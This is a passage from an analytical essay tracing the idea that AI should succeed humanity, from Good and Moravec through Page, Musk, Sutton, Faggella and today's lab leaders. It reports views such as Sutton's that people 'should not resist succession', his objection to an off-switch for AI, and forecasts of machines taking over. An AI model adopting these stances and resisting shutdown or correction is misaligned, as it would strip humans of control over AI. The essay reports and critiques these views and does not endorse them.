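The third step follows from the definition. The fourth needs more support, because each generation could improve on the last by less and less, so that the series levels off. Good doesn't prove that this won't happen. In 1962 he had called it "odds on", meaning more likely than not, that machine intelligence has no such ceiling.

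Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that writers often leave out a condition Good attached to the last step. The machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good thus hoped to learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, but there is little reason to trust its advice on the subject if it isn't already docile.

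Good also opened the paper by declaring that human survival depended on building such a machine early. jefftk (2026), in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, interprets this as a fear that people would otherwise kill themselves off. By 1998 Good had changed his mind. In a short autobiography written for an award ceremony but not read aloud there, he wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and that "we are lemmings". Barrat got the text from Good's longtime assistant. Good gave no new argument about machines in it, and his mechanism was the same as before, but his view of the people who would build them had changed.

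### Moravec's children

None of these men thought that machines ought to replace people. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, came close to saying that they should in *Mind Children* (1988), and he made the prospect sound like good news. He describes a "postbiological" future in which the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny".

Moravec began with a calculation, set out in full in *After Life* (Moravec, 1989), an article adapted from the book. The retina was the best-understood large piece of the nervous system. It sends about a million signals to the brain ten times a second, and a computer needed at least 100 instructions to produce the equivalent of one signal. Matching the retina would therefore take at least a billion instructions per second. The whole brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume. Moravec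 chose a factor between these, 10,000, and arrived at ten trillion instructions per second for a human brain.

The price of computing had fallen a thousandfold every twenty years since the start of the twentieth century. A desk computer of the late 1980s was about a million times too weak, so on that trend it would catch up in forty years. If the compromise factor were ten times too high or too low, the date would move by only about seven years. A worse problem is that computing power doesn't supply the programs. In a 1995 talk, *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec expected these to come from four generations of general-purpose robots, each lasting about a decade, which would become steadily more competent until they surpassed people in mind and body.

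Moravec built a theory of evolution around the calculation. For most of history, life passed on information only through genes. Humans began to pass it on through culture as well, which they keep in brains, libraries and computers but which still needs human bodies to maintain it. Once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, culture will no longer need us. At that point, Moravec wrote, "our DNA will find itself out of a job". He meant this seriously, whereas Butler had been half joking when he made a similar comparison.

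Moravec uses the word "children" for a different purpose, to shape how readers feel about the change. In his account, today's machines need the care that a newborn does. Later they will work for us for a while, then leave to seek their own fortunes while we, the aged parents, quietly fade away. He thought very little need be lost, since the offspring would be able to remember almost everything about us and would benefit from doing so. In his later book *Robot*, Moravec (1999) says the machines will learn our skills and "share our goals and values". On this view, humanity should want the machines to outdo it, just as good parents want their children to outdo them. In the artist Dike Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, he saw "no alternative but retirement" for people in such a world and hoped we would manage it gracefully.

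### Moving a mind into a machine

Moravec found the prospect of humanity's retirement disappointing. He wrote that a long life would lose its point if people spent it "staring stupidly" at machines that had to explain their discoveries in baby talk. He thought genetic engineering wouldn't help much, because brains made of protein would remain slow and fragile. In his view, an engineered superhuman would be a second-rate robot, preferable only "in the eyes of human chauvinists". He wanted a way for living people to join the machines, and he called it transmigration.

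The patient lies awake in an operating theatre, with a computer alongside. A robot surgeon opens the skull and places a hand covered in microscopic instruments on the brain. The hand scans the top few millimetres of tissue, and the surgeon writes a program that imitates how that layer behaves. The surgeon and patient compare the program's signals with the real ones and correct the differences. While the patient presses a button, the program's output replaces the tissue's, so the patient can check that nothing feels different. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the tissue and starts on the next layer. Eventually the skull is empty, the old body dies, and after a moment of darkness the patient wakes in a new body of any style, colour and material.

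The gradual procedure is meant to answer the worry that a copy of a person is not that person. The patient never loses consciousness or even a train of thought, so there seems to be no moment at which one person ends and another begins. But the button can't show that the patient's experience is unchanged, because the patient's report comes from the same signals that a perfect imitation of the tissue would reproduce. The patient would report "no difference" whatever had happened to the experience. Moravec also allows that the finished program could run on two machines at once. The two resulting people would go on to lead separate lives, so they couldn't both be the person who lay down on the table unless identity is much looser than most people think.

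Moravec accepted that it is looser, and worked out what might follow. He predicted that transferred minds would run a thousand times faster and would have to edit out boredom to cope. They would swap memories and skills until each held mostly other people's experiences. Individuals would become temporary bundles of mental fragments, "mere ripples" on a torrent of knowledge. Dolphins, elephants and whales could be included too, and their minds would enrich the whole. This civilisation would spread out from the sun, converting dead matter into mind. If it met others like it, they might merge, and the universe might become a single thinking being.

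By that stage, it's no longer clear how transmigration has helped the patient. The operation was meant to let "you and I, personally" take part, but parts of you and me end up scattered among strangers. Moravec's happy ending depends on the survival of what people know and make. His future will seem generous to a reader who cares about that, since it preserves even the whales, but most particular people are gone from it.

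### Weizenbaum's objection

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, thought the prospect monstrous. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, and he was dismayed by how readily people confided in it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that computers ought not to do certain tasks, even if they can. He had left Nazi Germany with his family as a boy, and he later debated Moravec in public in Germany.

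Moravec described the debate to a journalist in April 2026, in his first interview in many years. The Chinese site Huxiu (虎嗅网) retold the interview in *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026). As Moravec remembered it, Weizenbaum said that what they were discussing amounted to the genocide of biological humans, and the audience plainly sided with Weizenbaum. Moravec recalled thinking in response that no species lasts forever.

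That reply doesn't meet the charge. No person lasts forever either, and nobody accepts this as a defence of killing. Moravec could have given a better answer, that he pictured parents fading away with the option of joining their children, whereas genocide is something people do to victims on purpose. But he had also conceded that it might end in an Oedipal conflict, with robots that had evolved in space coming back to destroy the last of their biological ancestors. According to Huxiu, he didn't wish for this, but didn't seem much troubled by it. Weizenbaum's word is harsh but not absurd for a builder who foresees that ending and carries on.

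When Moravec compared intelligent machines to our children, his optimism depended partly on the assumption that engineers would write every detail of the machines' motives. In 1989 he had compared neural networks to slugs and expected robotics to bring the fastest progress on the hardest problems. But today's leading systems are neural networks, which acquire their abilities from data, and he told his interviewer that the way they get around restrictions shows how poorly control will work. If nobody can write the machines' values in, it's much less certain that they will share ours, as his comparison to children assumed. At 77, he still thinks that we will have to make way for them, but he doesn't want to upload his own mind because he thinks it sounds uncomfortable.

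### Heirs, a waking universe and a war

Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, gave the child comparison the authority of one of the field's founders. His essay *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994), in *Scientific American*, answers its own title: "Yes, but they will be our children." Minsky gets there by way of medicine. To live much longer, people will have to replace worn-out parts, eventually including parts of the brain, and by doing so they will turn themselves into machines. He thought the amount of material to copy might be small. Experiments by the psychologist Thomas Landauer suggested that people store about two bits of information a second. Over twelve hours a day for a hundred years, that comes to some three billion bits, less than a compact disc holds. (Landauer was measuring what people can later recall or recognise, and there may be a good deal more to a mind.)

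Minsky believed that people and machines would merge, so he saw little sense in talking of "us" and "them", and he credited Moravec with the better attitude. He also argued that we owe our minds to all the creatures that lived and died during evolution, and that our job is to make sure their struggle doesn't end in "meaningless waste". This is moving, but it is a weak argument, because those creatures were trying to stay alive and raise their young, and it is hard to see how we could owe it to them to build robots.

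The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the story its best-known timetable. He called its turning point the Singularity, a term already in use. In a 1993 essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the novelist Vernor Vinge traced it to a conversation the mathematician John von Neumann had about accelerating progress, and quoted Good to tie it to superhuman intelligence. Kurzweil's growth curves draw heavily on Moravec's, as Huxiu notes. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) divides the history of the universe into six epochs. In the first four, information is held in atoms, then DNA, then brains, then technology. In the fifth, human and machine intelligence merge, and the Singularity arrives in 2045. In the sixth, "the universe wakes up" as intelligence spreads from Earth and reorganises matter and energy everywhere into something that can compute.

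Kurzweil counts the new intelligence as human because it grows out of human civilisation and merges with it. He therefore doesn't think it replaces humanity, which makes him a transhumanist rather than a successionist. He also says that evolution moves towards what religions have meant by God but never quite reaches it. His argument doesn't fully support the metaphor of waking, though. Matter that computes doesn't necessarily experience anything, so a universe full of computation might not be awake.

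Hugo de Garis, who built "artificial brains" out of evolving circuits, agreed that godlike machines were coming and expected a war over them. He calls these machines artilects, short for artificial intellects, and thinks one could exceed a human brain by a factor of a trillion trillion. In *The Artilect War* (2005), he imagines humanity splitting over whether to build them. The Cosmists see building them as humanity's destiny and almost as a religion. The Terrans think no such goal justifies the risk, because artilects might come to care about us as little as we care about mosquitoes. A third party, the Cyborgists, hope to avoid the choice by adding artilect parts to themselves, but the Terrans soon see them as artilects too.

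De Garis expects the Terrans to strike first, late in this century, because they have to act before the machines are too strong to stop. He predicts billions of dead by extending the rising death tolls of past wars. A trend based on a handful of wars can't support that number, and his two parties are types he invented before many people belonged to either. But he stated the moral choice more openly than Moravec or Kurzweil had. His Cosmists know that the project may kill everyone and think it worth doing anyway. De Garis sided with them, with misgivings, and wrote that the prospect of building godlike creatures filled him with "religious awe".

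### Where today's words come from

These writers read one another, and some of the links are documented. Turing named Butler, Vinge quoted Good, and Minsky credited Moravec. A founder who uses one of their phrases today may not have read the book it came from.

The description of AIs as humanity's "children" comes mostly from Moravec, although Turing had compared machines to children for a different purpose. Richard Sutton now uses the term to defend succession. It still has the double meaning it had in *Mind Children*, where humanity's heirs may be new machines or people who have moved into machines. Spinney (2026), in *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?*, relays a researcher's account of a Silicon Valley dinner at which the host told his guests that theirs was the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically, since they could upload themselves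 instead. The host's "child" would therefore be himself, rather than a robot that was supposed to outlive its parents, as in Moravec. The article's version of the remark is a third-hand paraphrase.

The idea of AI as the "next step in evolution" starts with Butler, who also gave the debate the word "successors". Moravec turned Butler's joke into a theory, and he and Kurzweil extended it to the whole universe. Torres quotes Vox's description of successionists as calling AI "our rightful heir" and the next step in "cosmic evolution". The two phrases come from different arguments. The idea that AI has a right to inherit comes from the family metaphor. Evolution gives survivors no such right, and natural selection doesn't make what comes next better than what came before.

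Talk of building a god comes from the most varied sources. Wiener used religious language to warn engineers about themselves. Good wrote in 1965 that man would probably construct "the deus ex machina in his own image", a pun on the stage machinery that lowered gods into Greek plays. He repeated the line in 1998 beside his remark about lemmings. De Garis treated god-building seriously, as a cause that people might kill for. In her 2026 essay, Teslo uses her own phrase, "AI God", for the ruler that her resigned engineer expects.

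## Which technology leaders hold the view today, and what have they said?

Very few technology leaders have said publicly that AI should take humanity's place. Richard Sutton and Daniel Faggella have said so repeatedly. Larry Page's name comes up most often, but he has not said so publicly. What people know of his view comes from those who heard him argue with Elon Musk.

### Page, Musk and the word "speciesist"

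The fullest account of Musk and Page's argument is in *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times history of the AI race based on interviews with more than 80 people, including two who were at the party where it happened. In July 2015, on the first night of Musk's three-day 44th birthday celebration in the Napa Valley, he and Page, then Google's chief executive, debated AI by a fire pit. Page said that humans would eventually merge with intelligent machines, and that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources, with the best winning. Musk replied that in that case the machines would destroy humanity. Page insisted that his utopia was worth pursuing, and finally called Musk a "specieist" (usually spelled "speciesist").

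Tegmark had described the quarrel six years earlier in *Life 3.0* (2017). He recalled Page arguing that "digital life is the natural and desirable next step" in "cosmic evolution". Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* repeats these words from a Wall Street Journal essay. If Tegmark remembered correctly, Page wanted succession as well as expecting it. But Tegmark was summarising a long conversation, and "desirable" may be his word rather than Page's.

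Musk has since told the story under oath. He testified in a federal court in Oakland on 28 April 2026, in his lawsuit accusing OpenAI, which he co-founded, of betraying its nonprofit mission. "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist,'" he told the jury, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* reports that Musk also said he had asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page answered it "would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survives".

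Metz and colleagues portray Page as an optimist who expects people to merge with machines, which is close to transhumanism, while Musk portrays him as someone who could watch humanity die out without regret. Both accounts could be true of the same evening, since Page may have been answering a hypothetical question about an outcome he thought unlikely. Several people support the account of the insult, but only Musk reports the remark about extinction.

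Testifying under oath gave Musk a reason not to lie, but he could still have misremembered an eleven-year-old conversation. He also had a reason to make Page sound reckless, because his case depended on his having started OpenAI to protect the public from companies like Google. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) notes that he had told the story many times before. Courthouse News described him as monotone for most of that day's testimony and most animated when he talked about Page.

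Accounts differ on the date. *The control key* (2023), an excerpt from Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, places the debate at Musk's birthday party in 2013, and Fortune (2023) follows Isaacson. The evidence for 2015 is better. Metz and colleagues, whose sources included guests, tied the quarrel to a particular birthday, and Musk himself said in court that it happened in 2015. Page was also still praising Musk in 2014, when he told an interviewer that he would rather give his money to Musk than to charity. Isaacson may still be partly right. Musk says that he used to stay at Page's house once or twice a month and that they discussed AI dozens or even hundreds of times, so they could easily have argued about the same thing in 2013 as well.

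Musk's account of how the friendship ended isn't quite consistent either. He has called the insult "the last straw", but he also testified that Page stopped speaking to him after he hired Ilya Sutskever, one of Google's leading AI scientists, for OpenAI. Page might have resented losing Sutskever regardless of his views on humanity's future.

Page has never publicly given his own version. Two other phrases often associated with him appear in *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, where Lovely writes that Page thinks superintelligent AI is "just the next step in evolution" and has reportedly dismissed efforts to protect human consciousness as "sentimental nonsense". In Isaacson's biography, "sentimental nonsense" is a summary of Page's attitude, not a quotation. The closest thing to first-hand evidence is from that 2014 interview, where Page explained his admiration for Musk by saying, "He wants to go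 to Mars, to back up humanity," and called this "a worthy goal". He was talking about rockets, not AI, but the remark fits poorly with the idea that he doesn't care whether humans survive.

### Musk's own position

In August 2014 Musk wrote on Twitter that he hoped humans were "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". He added that, unfortunately, it was "increasingly probable" that they were. In his October 2026 post, he called spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition" for the bootloader. His forecast hardly changed in those twelve years, but he now seems able to describe the outcome he once feared as an achievement.

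In between, Musk looked for ways to keep people involved. He told the Oakland jury that the goal of Neuralink, his brain-implant company, was "AI safety" through "AI-human symbiosis", which is a transhumanist answer to succession. Vox counts him among the transhumanists on these grounds, but adds that he may no longer be one.

By July 2026, Elon Musk had given up on slowing AI down. He told The Economist that superintelligence was inevitable and that trying to stop it was pointless. Advanced Television's summary of the interview, *Musk* (2026), also reports his prediction that AI's computing power would exceed the sum of all human intelligence within five years. He still described his mission as preserving human consciousness and carrying it into the far future. He said Mars had been one means to that end and AI was now another.

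Musk's remarks about God come from a different interview, the first episode of *God Coded*, a podcast from Tablet magazine released on 1 December 2026. The Christian Post's *Elon Musk says there is a 'good chance' humans are created* (2026) reports that the host, Liel Leibovitz, asked how anyone could call human consciousness superior to a really advanced AI without believing that God created humans in his image. "Good chance we are, in fact," Musk replied. He then said his engineers are making Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, "in our image," and added, "So I guess, to Optimus, we are the gods."

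Musk said this while praising the design of the human hand and explaining why a robot should have one. He cast humans as gods and the robot as their creature, which out of context sounds like the creator-god vision in its purest form, but he didn't say the robot ought to take over. He also didn't answer Leibovitz's question. Sharing God's image might explain why humans matter, but Musk gave no reason to think an AI made in our image would matter less.

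Musk also predicted that people would worship AI. InfoVaticana's *Elon Musk* (2026), a Spanish Catholic site's report on the episode, reports him as saying that someone will inevitably do so, because people worship practically anything and a superintelligence will seem more or less divine. He also told the ending of Fredric Brown's "Answer" without naming Brown, calling it an old joke from the AI world. Musk didn't profess any such religion himself.

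Leibovitz also asked Musk directly about the bootloader. In Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), an edited Chinese translation, Musk answers that digital intelligence will exceed biological intelligence by a factor of millions or more. But he wants people to remain as a kind of backup because, he says, nobody yet knows how robust digital minds are, whereas humans have proved hardy on Earth. He would like AI to maximise the freedom of action of all humanity, an idea he heard at a conference in Puerto Rico years ago. He also criticises "extinctionists", who think the planet would be better off without people, and suggests that they start with themselves.

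Musk's favorite future is that of Iain M. Banks's *Culture* novels, where superintelligent machines look after people, help them flourish, and make nearly all the important decisions. His ideal is therefore close to what Teslo calls handoverism. Neither this ideal nor the October post makes him the kind of successionist who would accept the end of the species, although some readers took the post that way.

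### A church for the machine

In 2015 Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who helped to build Google's self-driving cars, registered a religious organisation in California called Way of the Future. It attracted little notice until Wired reported on its paperwork in the autumn of 2017. In documents for the tax authorities, the organisation gave its purpose as "the realization, acceptance, and worship of a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". Levandowski was its Dean, a post he would hold until he died or resigned.

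"What is going to be created will effectively be a god," Levandowski told Wired that November. He meant something a billion times smarter than the smartest human, not a god that throws lightning, and he couldn't think of a better word for it. He expected such a being to end up in charge, and said he wanted a peaceful transfer of control over the planet "from humans to whatever". He hoped the machine would treat humans as beloved elders and let them keep their rights. Moravec had described a similar retirement for humanity, but Levandowski thought humanity should start making a good impression on its successor at once.

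Levandowski forecast succession and wanted to help it along, assuming that humans would survive. Legal documents and interviews he gave willingly are good evidence of this. It is less clear how much of a church he had, since it held no regular services and had no building. At the time, Waymo, Google's self-driving car company, had accused him of taking its trade secrets to Uber. A judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison in August 2020, and President Trump pardoned him the following January.

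TechCrunch reported in February 2021 that Anthony Levandowski had closed his AI church, Way of the Future, at the end of 2020 and given its funds, about $175,000, to the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, a civil rights organisation. In November 2023, a year after ChatGPT appeared, he told Bloomberg that he was reviving the church and that a couple of thousand people had joined him. Even if that figure is right, the church is very small for the amount of attention it has received.

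### Eleven years of Richard Sutton

Sutton has much more influence within AI research. He shared the 2024 Turing Award, the field's highest honour, for founding modern reinforcement learning, and he has publicly defended succession since at least 2015.

In January of that year, he and Musk attended the Puerto Rico conference, which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit Tegmark co-founded, organised to bring AI researchers together with people worried about the technology. Sutton's undated slides in *Creating Human-level AI*, on the institute's website, probably come from the same meeting, since their chart of Go-playing programs stops in 2014. In them, he gives human-level AI a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2030, a 50 percent chance by 2040 and a 10 percent chance of never arriving.

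The slides end with what Sutton calls "the enslavement problem". He defines a slave as someone who works for another against their will and would stop if not coerced. He calls slavery wrong and thinks it fails in the long run, so people who make superintelligent slaves will have superintelligent enemies. "Nevertheless, many here are trying to make slavery work," he adds, presumably referring to the safety researchers in the room. He would rather share power with AIs, under laws and institutions that make this work. He warns that "conventional humans will be less important" and advises his audience to "Lose your sense of entitlement".

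Humans are still around in that picture, competing and cooperating with machines. But in a 2015 talk that Lovely quotes, Sutton also considered the possibility that everything fails and AI kills us all. He asked whether it was "so bad that humans are not the final form of intelligent life", and clearly didn't expect the answer to be yes.

By July 2023, Sutton was saying both that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession". This is the clearest statement of successionism by any leading AI researcher, because he acknowledges the worst outcome and still recommends acceptance.

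Sutton sounded more tentative in a 2025 interview for the Wall Street Journal essay that Landymore describes. He compared making AI to having children and asked whether any parent would want a button to turn a child off for doing the wrong thing. He saw nothing sacred about humans, though he considered them the most interesting part of the universe for now. If humans were really holding the universe back from being the best it could be, he said of their going, "I think it would be OK." He did not say that they are holding it back.

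Sutton gave a talk, *The future of AI*, at the University of California, Los Angeles, in February 2026. In the abstract, he describes AI as the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe", which people should therefore embrace "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". He also argues against centralised control of AI based on fear, as he does for people. He wrote the abstract himself, so the wording is not in doubt, but he doesn't mention what happens to humans. Listeners who hadn't heard his 2015 or 2023 talks might reasonably have imagined that they would be part of this future.

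Sutton also builds AI. In July 2026 he left Keen Technologies, games programmer John Carmack's start-up, to found Oak Lab with his collaborator Khurram Javed. They want to make an agent that learns continually from its own experience on about 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses, according to *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026). Sutton called current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient". He presented the company as a path towards understanding intelligence. He didn't describe it as a contribution to succession, though by his own account of the future it would be one. He has never run one of the giant laboratories, so his influence has come mainly through his ideas and students.

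### Verdon's movement and its famous friends

Guillaume Verdon started e/acc on Twitter under the name Based Beff Jezos, and Forbes revealed his identity in December 2023. Vox describes his position as a call to develop advanced AI as fast as possible, "even at the expense of humanity". That phrase is the reporter's, and it goes a little further than Verdon's own statement that e/acc has no particular allegiance to biology. His statement expresses indifference about who carries intelligence into the future, which falls short of wanting humans gone. Still, someone indifferent to humanity's replacement will do nothing to prevent it, and Verdon wants to speed up the process that might cause it.

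Several much richer and more powerful people have associated themselves with e/acc. Vox presents them as having "come on board", but they didn't all mean the same thing by their gestures.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen went furthest in print, listing e/acc's leading writers among the "patron saints" of his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October 2023. The long list also includes Ada Lovelace, Adam Smith and Andy Warhol. He named "existential risk" and "tech ethics" among what he considers enemies of progress, and he called deaths that AI could have prevented, had nobody slowed it down, "a form of murder". But that argument is about saving human lives. Four months earlier, in *Why AI Will Save the World*, he had described AI as something that people build, own, use and control. Andreessen shares Verdon's impatience and many of his opponents. Judging by his essays, though, he expects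 AI to serve him and doesn't accept the premise that it could become anyone's successor.

Garry Tan, who runs the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media profile and invested in Verdon's company, which is trying to build extremely efficient computers. Tan may privately agree with everything Verdon has written, but neither act shows that he does. Adding the label was easy and could mean little more than a dislike of regulation. Investing took more commitment, but an investor might back cheaper computing without having any opinion about the destiny of the universe.

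Sam Altman told Verdon on X, "you cannot outaccelerate me." He was boasting about speed, probably as a joke, when his company was ahead in the race, and he didn't say whether AI should replace people. He has made similar remarks before. A few months before he co-founded OpenAI, he said that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", and then that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". This was a gloomy forecast, though critics quote it as if it were a plan. At most, it shows that he was willing to joke about an outcome he took somewhat seriously.

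### An evening in New York

Faggella's symposium gathered people who wanted to discuss AI replacing humanity. Vox's reporter saw staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI there, along with people from think tanks that help shape American AI policy. She could name only the keynote speakers, so readers can't tell who the companies' employees were, how senior they were, or whether they agreed with what they heard.

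In his keynote, Faggella invited the audience to consider "unpolite, uncouth" possibilities. He suggested that consciousness might be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, a flame for which humanity is only the current torch. If AI could carry it further and have experiences better than any human can imagine, he said, perhaps people should let it. He thought it silly to try to preserve the species as it is, and contrasted "cosmic questions" with a morality tied forever "to 23 chromosomes". The audience applauded loudly. He told the Wall Street Journal that "opposable thumbs" would not remain the seat of all moral value until the end of the universe.

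Faggella wants AI to succeed humanity, but only if it can feel. By his argument, humanity would have no reason to make way for an AI that felt nothing, because it would not be carrying the flame.

The couple of dozen people who went for drinks afterwards disagreed with one another. Some were transhumanists who hoped to keep a version of humanity going, and not everybody accepted the label "successionist". A biologist wanted AI to work out how to merge with humans, after which people should "take it off the leash" and let it direct its own evolution and ours. He said only a select group of humans would make it through. A researcher from one of the major AI companies didn't think anybody needed to make it through. He said he was "okay with it" on "the cosmic level" because AI systems have learned from human writing, so the human spirit would live on in them.

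His argument for accepting human extinction is weak, because a library also preserves human writing, and few people would see that as a reason not to mind if all its readers died. But he is the only person in this record who works at a leading laboratory and has told a journalist that human extinction would be acceptable, though he did so anonymously.

The table below starts with the strongest endorsement of succession, if every report is taken at face value. The last column is a guide to how reliable each report is.

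| Person | Forecasts, accepts or wants succession? | Best evidence | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Faggella | Wants it, if the AI is worthy | Keynote, September 2025, in Vox | High: a talk under his own name |
| Richard Sutton | Forecasts it and wants people to embrace it | Slides from about 2015; remarks of July 2023; UCLA abstract, February 2026 | Very high: his own words over eleven years |
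| Guillaume Verdon | Wants intelligence to grow and accepts non-human heirs | His writing on e/acc, from 2022 | High, though critics often sharpen it |
| Larry Page | Wants it, by others' accounts | Quarrel of July 2015, in Metz and colleagues; Musk's testimony, April 2026 | Low for his wider view, fair for the word "speciesist" |
| Unnamed AI company researcher | Accepts it, including extinction | Conversation, September 2025, in Vox | Low: anonymous and informal |
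| Anthony Levandowski | Forecasts it and wants a peaceful handover that humans survive | Tax documents and interview, 2017 | High |
| Elon Musk | Forecasts it and accepts it if humans survive | Tablet interview, December 2026; posts of 2014 and 2026 | High, but his tone has shifted |
| Garry Tan | Unknown | Profile label and an investment | Low: gestures only |
| Sam Altman | Jokes about catastrophe; no endorsement | One undated post to Verdon; a remark from 2015 | Low: a boast and a joke |
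| Marc Andreessen | Wants rapid AI progress under human control | Two essays, June and October 2023 | High, and it counts against calling him a successionist |

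## How do the domesticated versions differ from the grandiose ones?

The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft's AI division all write, as Andreessen does, that AI should serve people. Most of them also expect to build machines that outperform people at nearly everything, which is what Sutton expects. The domesticated versions of the creator-god vision therefore differ from the grandiose ones mainly in who decides what happens once the machines exist and in how important the builders make themselves sound, rather than in what they forecast.

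Altman's blog post *The Merge* (2017) is grandiose, while his *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) is domesticated. A year later, he and Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, updated the later post in a company plan. *Built for broad benefit* (2026) compares AI to rural electrification. Amodei wrote about what could go right in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) and about what could go wrong in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published the letter *Personal Superintelligence* in July 2025. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, gave his position in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* in November 2025, and Microsoft followed it with a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026.

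| | Altman, 2017 | Altman, 2025–26 | Amodei, 2024–26 | Zuckerberg, 2025 | Suleyman and Microsoft, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name for the AI | Our "descendants"; a rival species | "A brain for the world"; tools | "A country of geniuses in a datacenter" | "Personal superintelligence"; a tool | "Humanist superintelligence" |
| Who decides | Unclear; algorithms already steer people | Users, within limits that society sets | Democracies, though AIs might one day run the economy | Each user, though Meta chooses what to release | Humans, forever |
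| What humans do afterwards | Merge with machines or fade away | Enjoy family life, find new jobs, choose "what is worth doing" | Pursue relationships and projects, mostly unpaid | Create, connect and follow their own aims | Stay in charge and enjoy the benefits |
| The maker's role | Designer of the next species | Supplier of something like electricity | One careful company among several | Supplier of devices and computing power | Guardian of human control |
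| Time scale | Most guesses fall between 2025 and 2075 | Under way; much AI research automated by 2028 | Powerful AI within a few years, then 5–10 years of upheaval | This decade is decisive | No release until people can prove control |
| Can people undo it? | It "probably cannot be stopped" | They may be able to slow it | They can slow it slightly but not stop it | He doesn't say | Models must accept shutdown |

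### From descendants to swimming in lakes

In *The Merge*, Altman reported that people in Silicon Valley liked to guess when humans and machines would merge. He thought the merge had already started, because phones controlled what people did, social media feeds determined how they felt, and he had found himself badly addicted to the internet.

He recommended a merge because he expected humanity and AI to come into conflict if both wanted to be the dominant species, since only one of them can be. He argued that superhuman AI is going to happen unless we destroy ourselves first, and that "we will be the first species ever to design our own descendants". A merge would put everybody on one team, so he called it "probably our best-case scenario". Otherwise humans might be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence", Musk's image from 2014, and then die away as a side branch of evolution.

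Altman therefore saw merging as partly a necessity, but he also hoped for it. Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, recalls a 2016 New Yorker interview in which Altman described people uploading their brains to the cloud and added, "I'd love that." He used the word "merge" very loosely. It could mean electrodes in the brain, or that people all "become really close friends with a chatbot". Friendship with a chatbot is not a merge in the sense that uploading a mind to a computer is, and a word that covered both was easy to reuse later for something milder.

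By 2025 Altman was writing that "the takeoff has started" and that people in the 2030s would still love their families, play games and swim in lakes. He estimated that an average ChatGPT query uses about as much energy as an oven does in a little over a second. He expected some whole classes of jobs to disappear, and thought the new jobs that replaced them might look as fake to us as our jobs would to a medieval farmer. He still expected the merge, but wrote that it "happens slowly" and that only "some people" will choose to connect their brains to computers.

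His forecast of what AI will do is, if anything, bolder than it was in 2017. He expects robots to build other robots, and thinks we may be able to do a decade's worth of research in a year or a month. He calls the use of AI to improve AI "a larval version of recursive self-improvement".

Both essays also describe the change as gradual. In 2017 this worried him, since "gradual processes are hard to notice", but by 2025 it reassured him, and he thought living through the change would feel "impressive but manageable". Both views could be right, because people can find each step manageable and still fail to notice where the steps are leading.

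Altman no longer mentions a conflict between two species, and he doesn't explain why he stopped expecting one. His plan in *The Gentle Singularity* is for the world to first solve alignment, so that AI systems reliably pursue what people "collectively really want over the long-term", then make superintelligence cheap and spread it widely. This implies that an aligned AI wouldn't compete with humanity for dominance. But alignment was still unsolved when he wrote this, as he acknowledged. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Altman was reassuring readers when the default is "for everything to be not fine".

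Altman has moved from designing our descendants to supplying useful tools, and in 2026 he made this domesticated claim more firmly. In a post of 1 May quoted by Torres, he said that OpenAI wants to build "tools to augment and elevate people" and "not entities to replace them". He had said something similar two years earlier, when he told The Advocate, an American magazine, that ChatGPT is "clearly a tool" and that a creature just makes a better film plot, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Sees AI As A Powerful Tool*. But he still uses grander language. On a podcast in July 2026 he said, "We are now, like, in the singularity", and *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he expected the result to be "awesome for the world".

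### Gods, prophets and a digital species

Zuckerberg has bluntly criticized AI builders who think they are doing something divine. "It's almost as if they think they're creating God or something ..." he told the YouTuber Kallaway in June 2024, as Rella reported for Entrepreneur.

Mark Zuckerberg objected mostly to the idea of a single AI god. Business Insider's *Mark Zuckerberg doesn't want to hear your talk about an AI 'God'* (2024) describes him as criticising people who chase "one true AI", when he wanted businesses and creators to make many AIs of their own. A year later, he was promising everyone a personal superintelligence. Having many AIs would make it harder for a single one to rule, which matters a good deal, but it wouldn't make any of them less capable. Several billion superintelligences could still leave humans with very little to decide.

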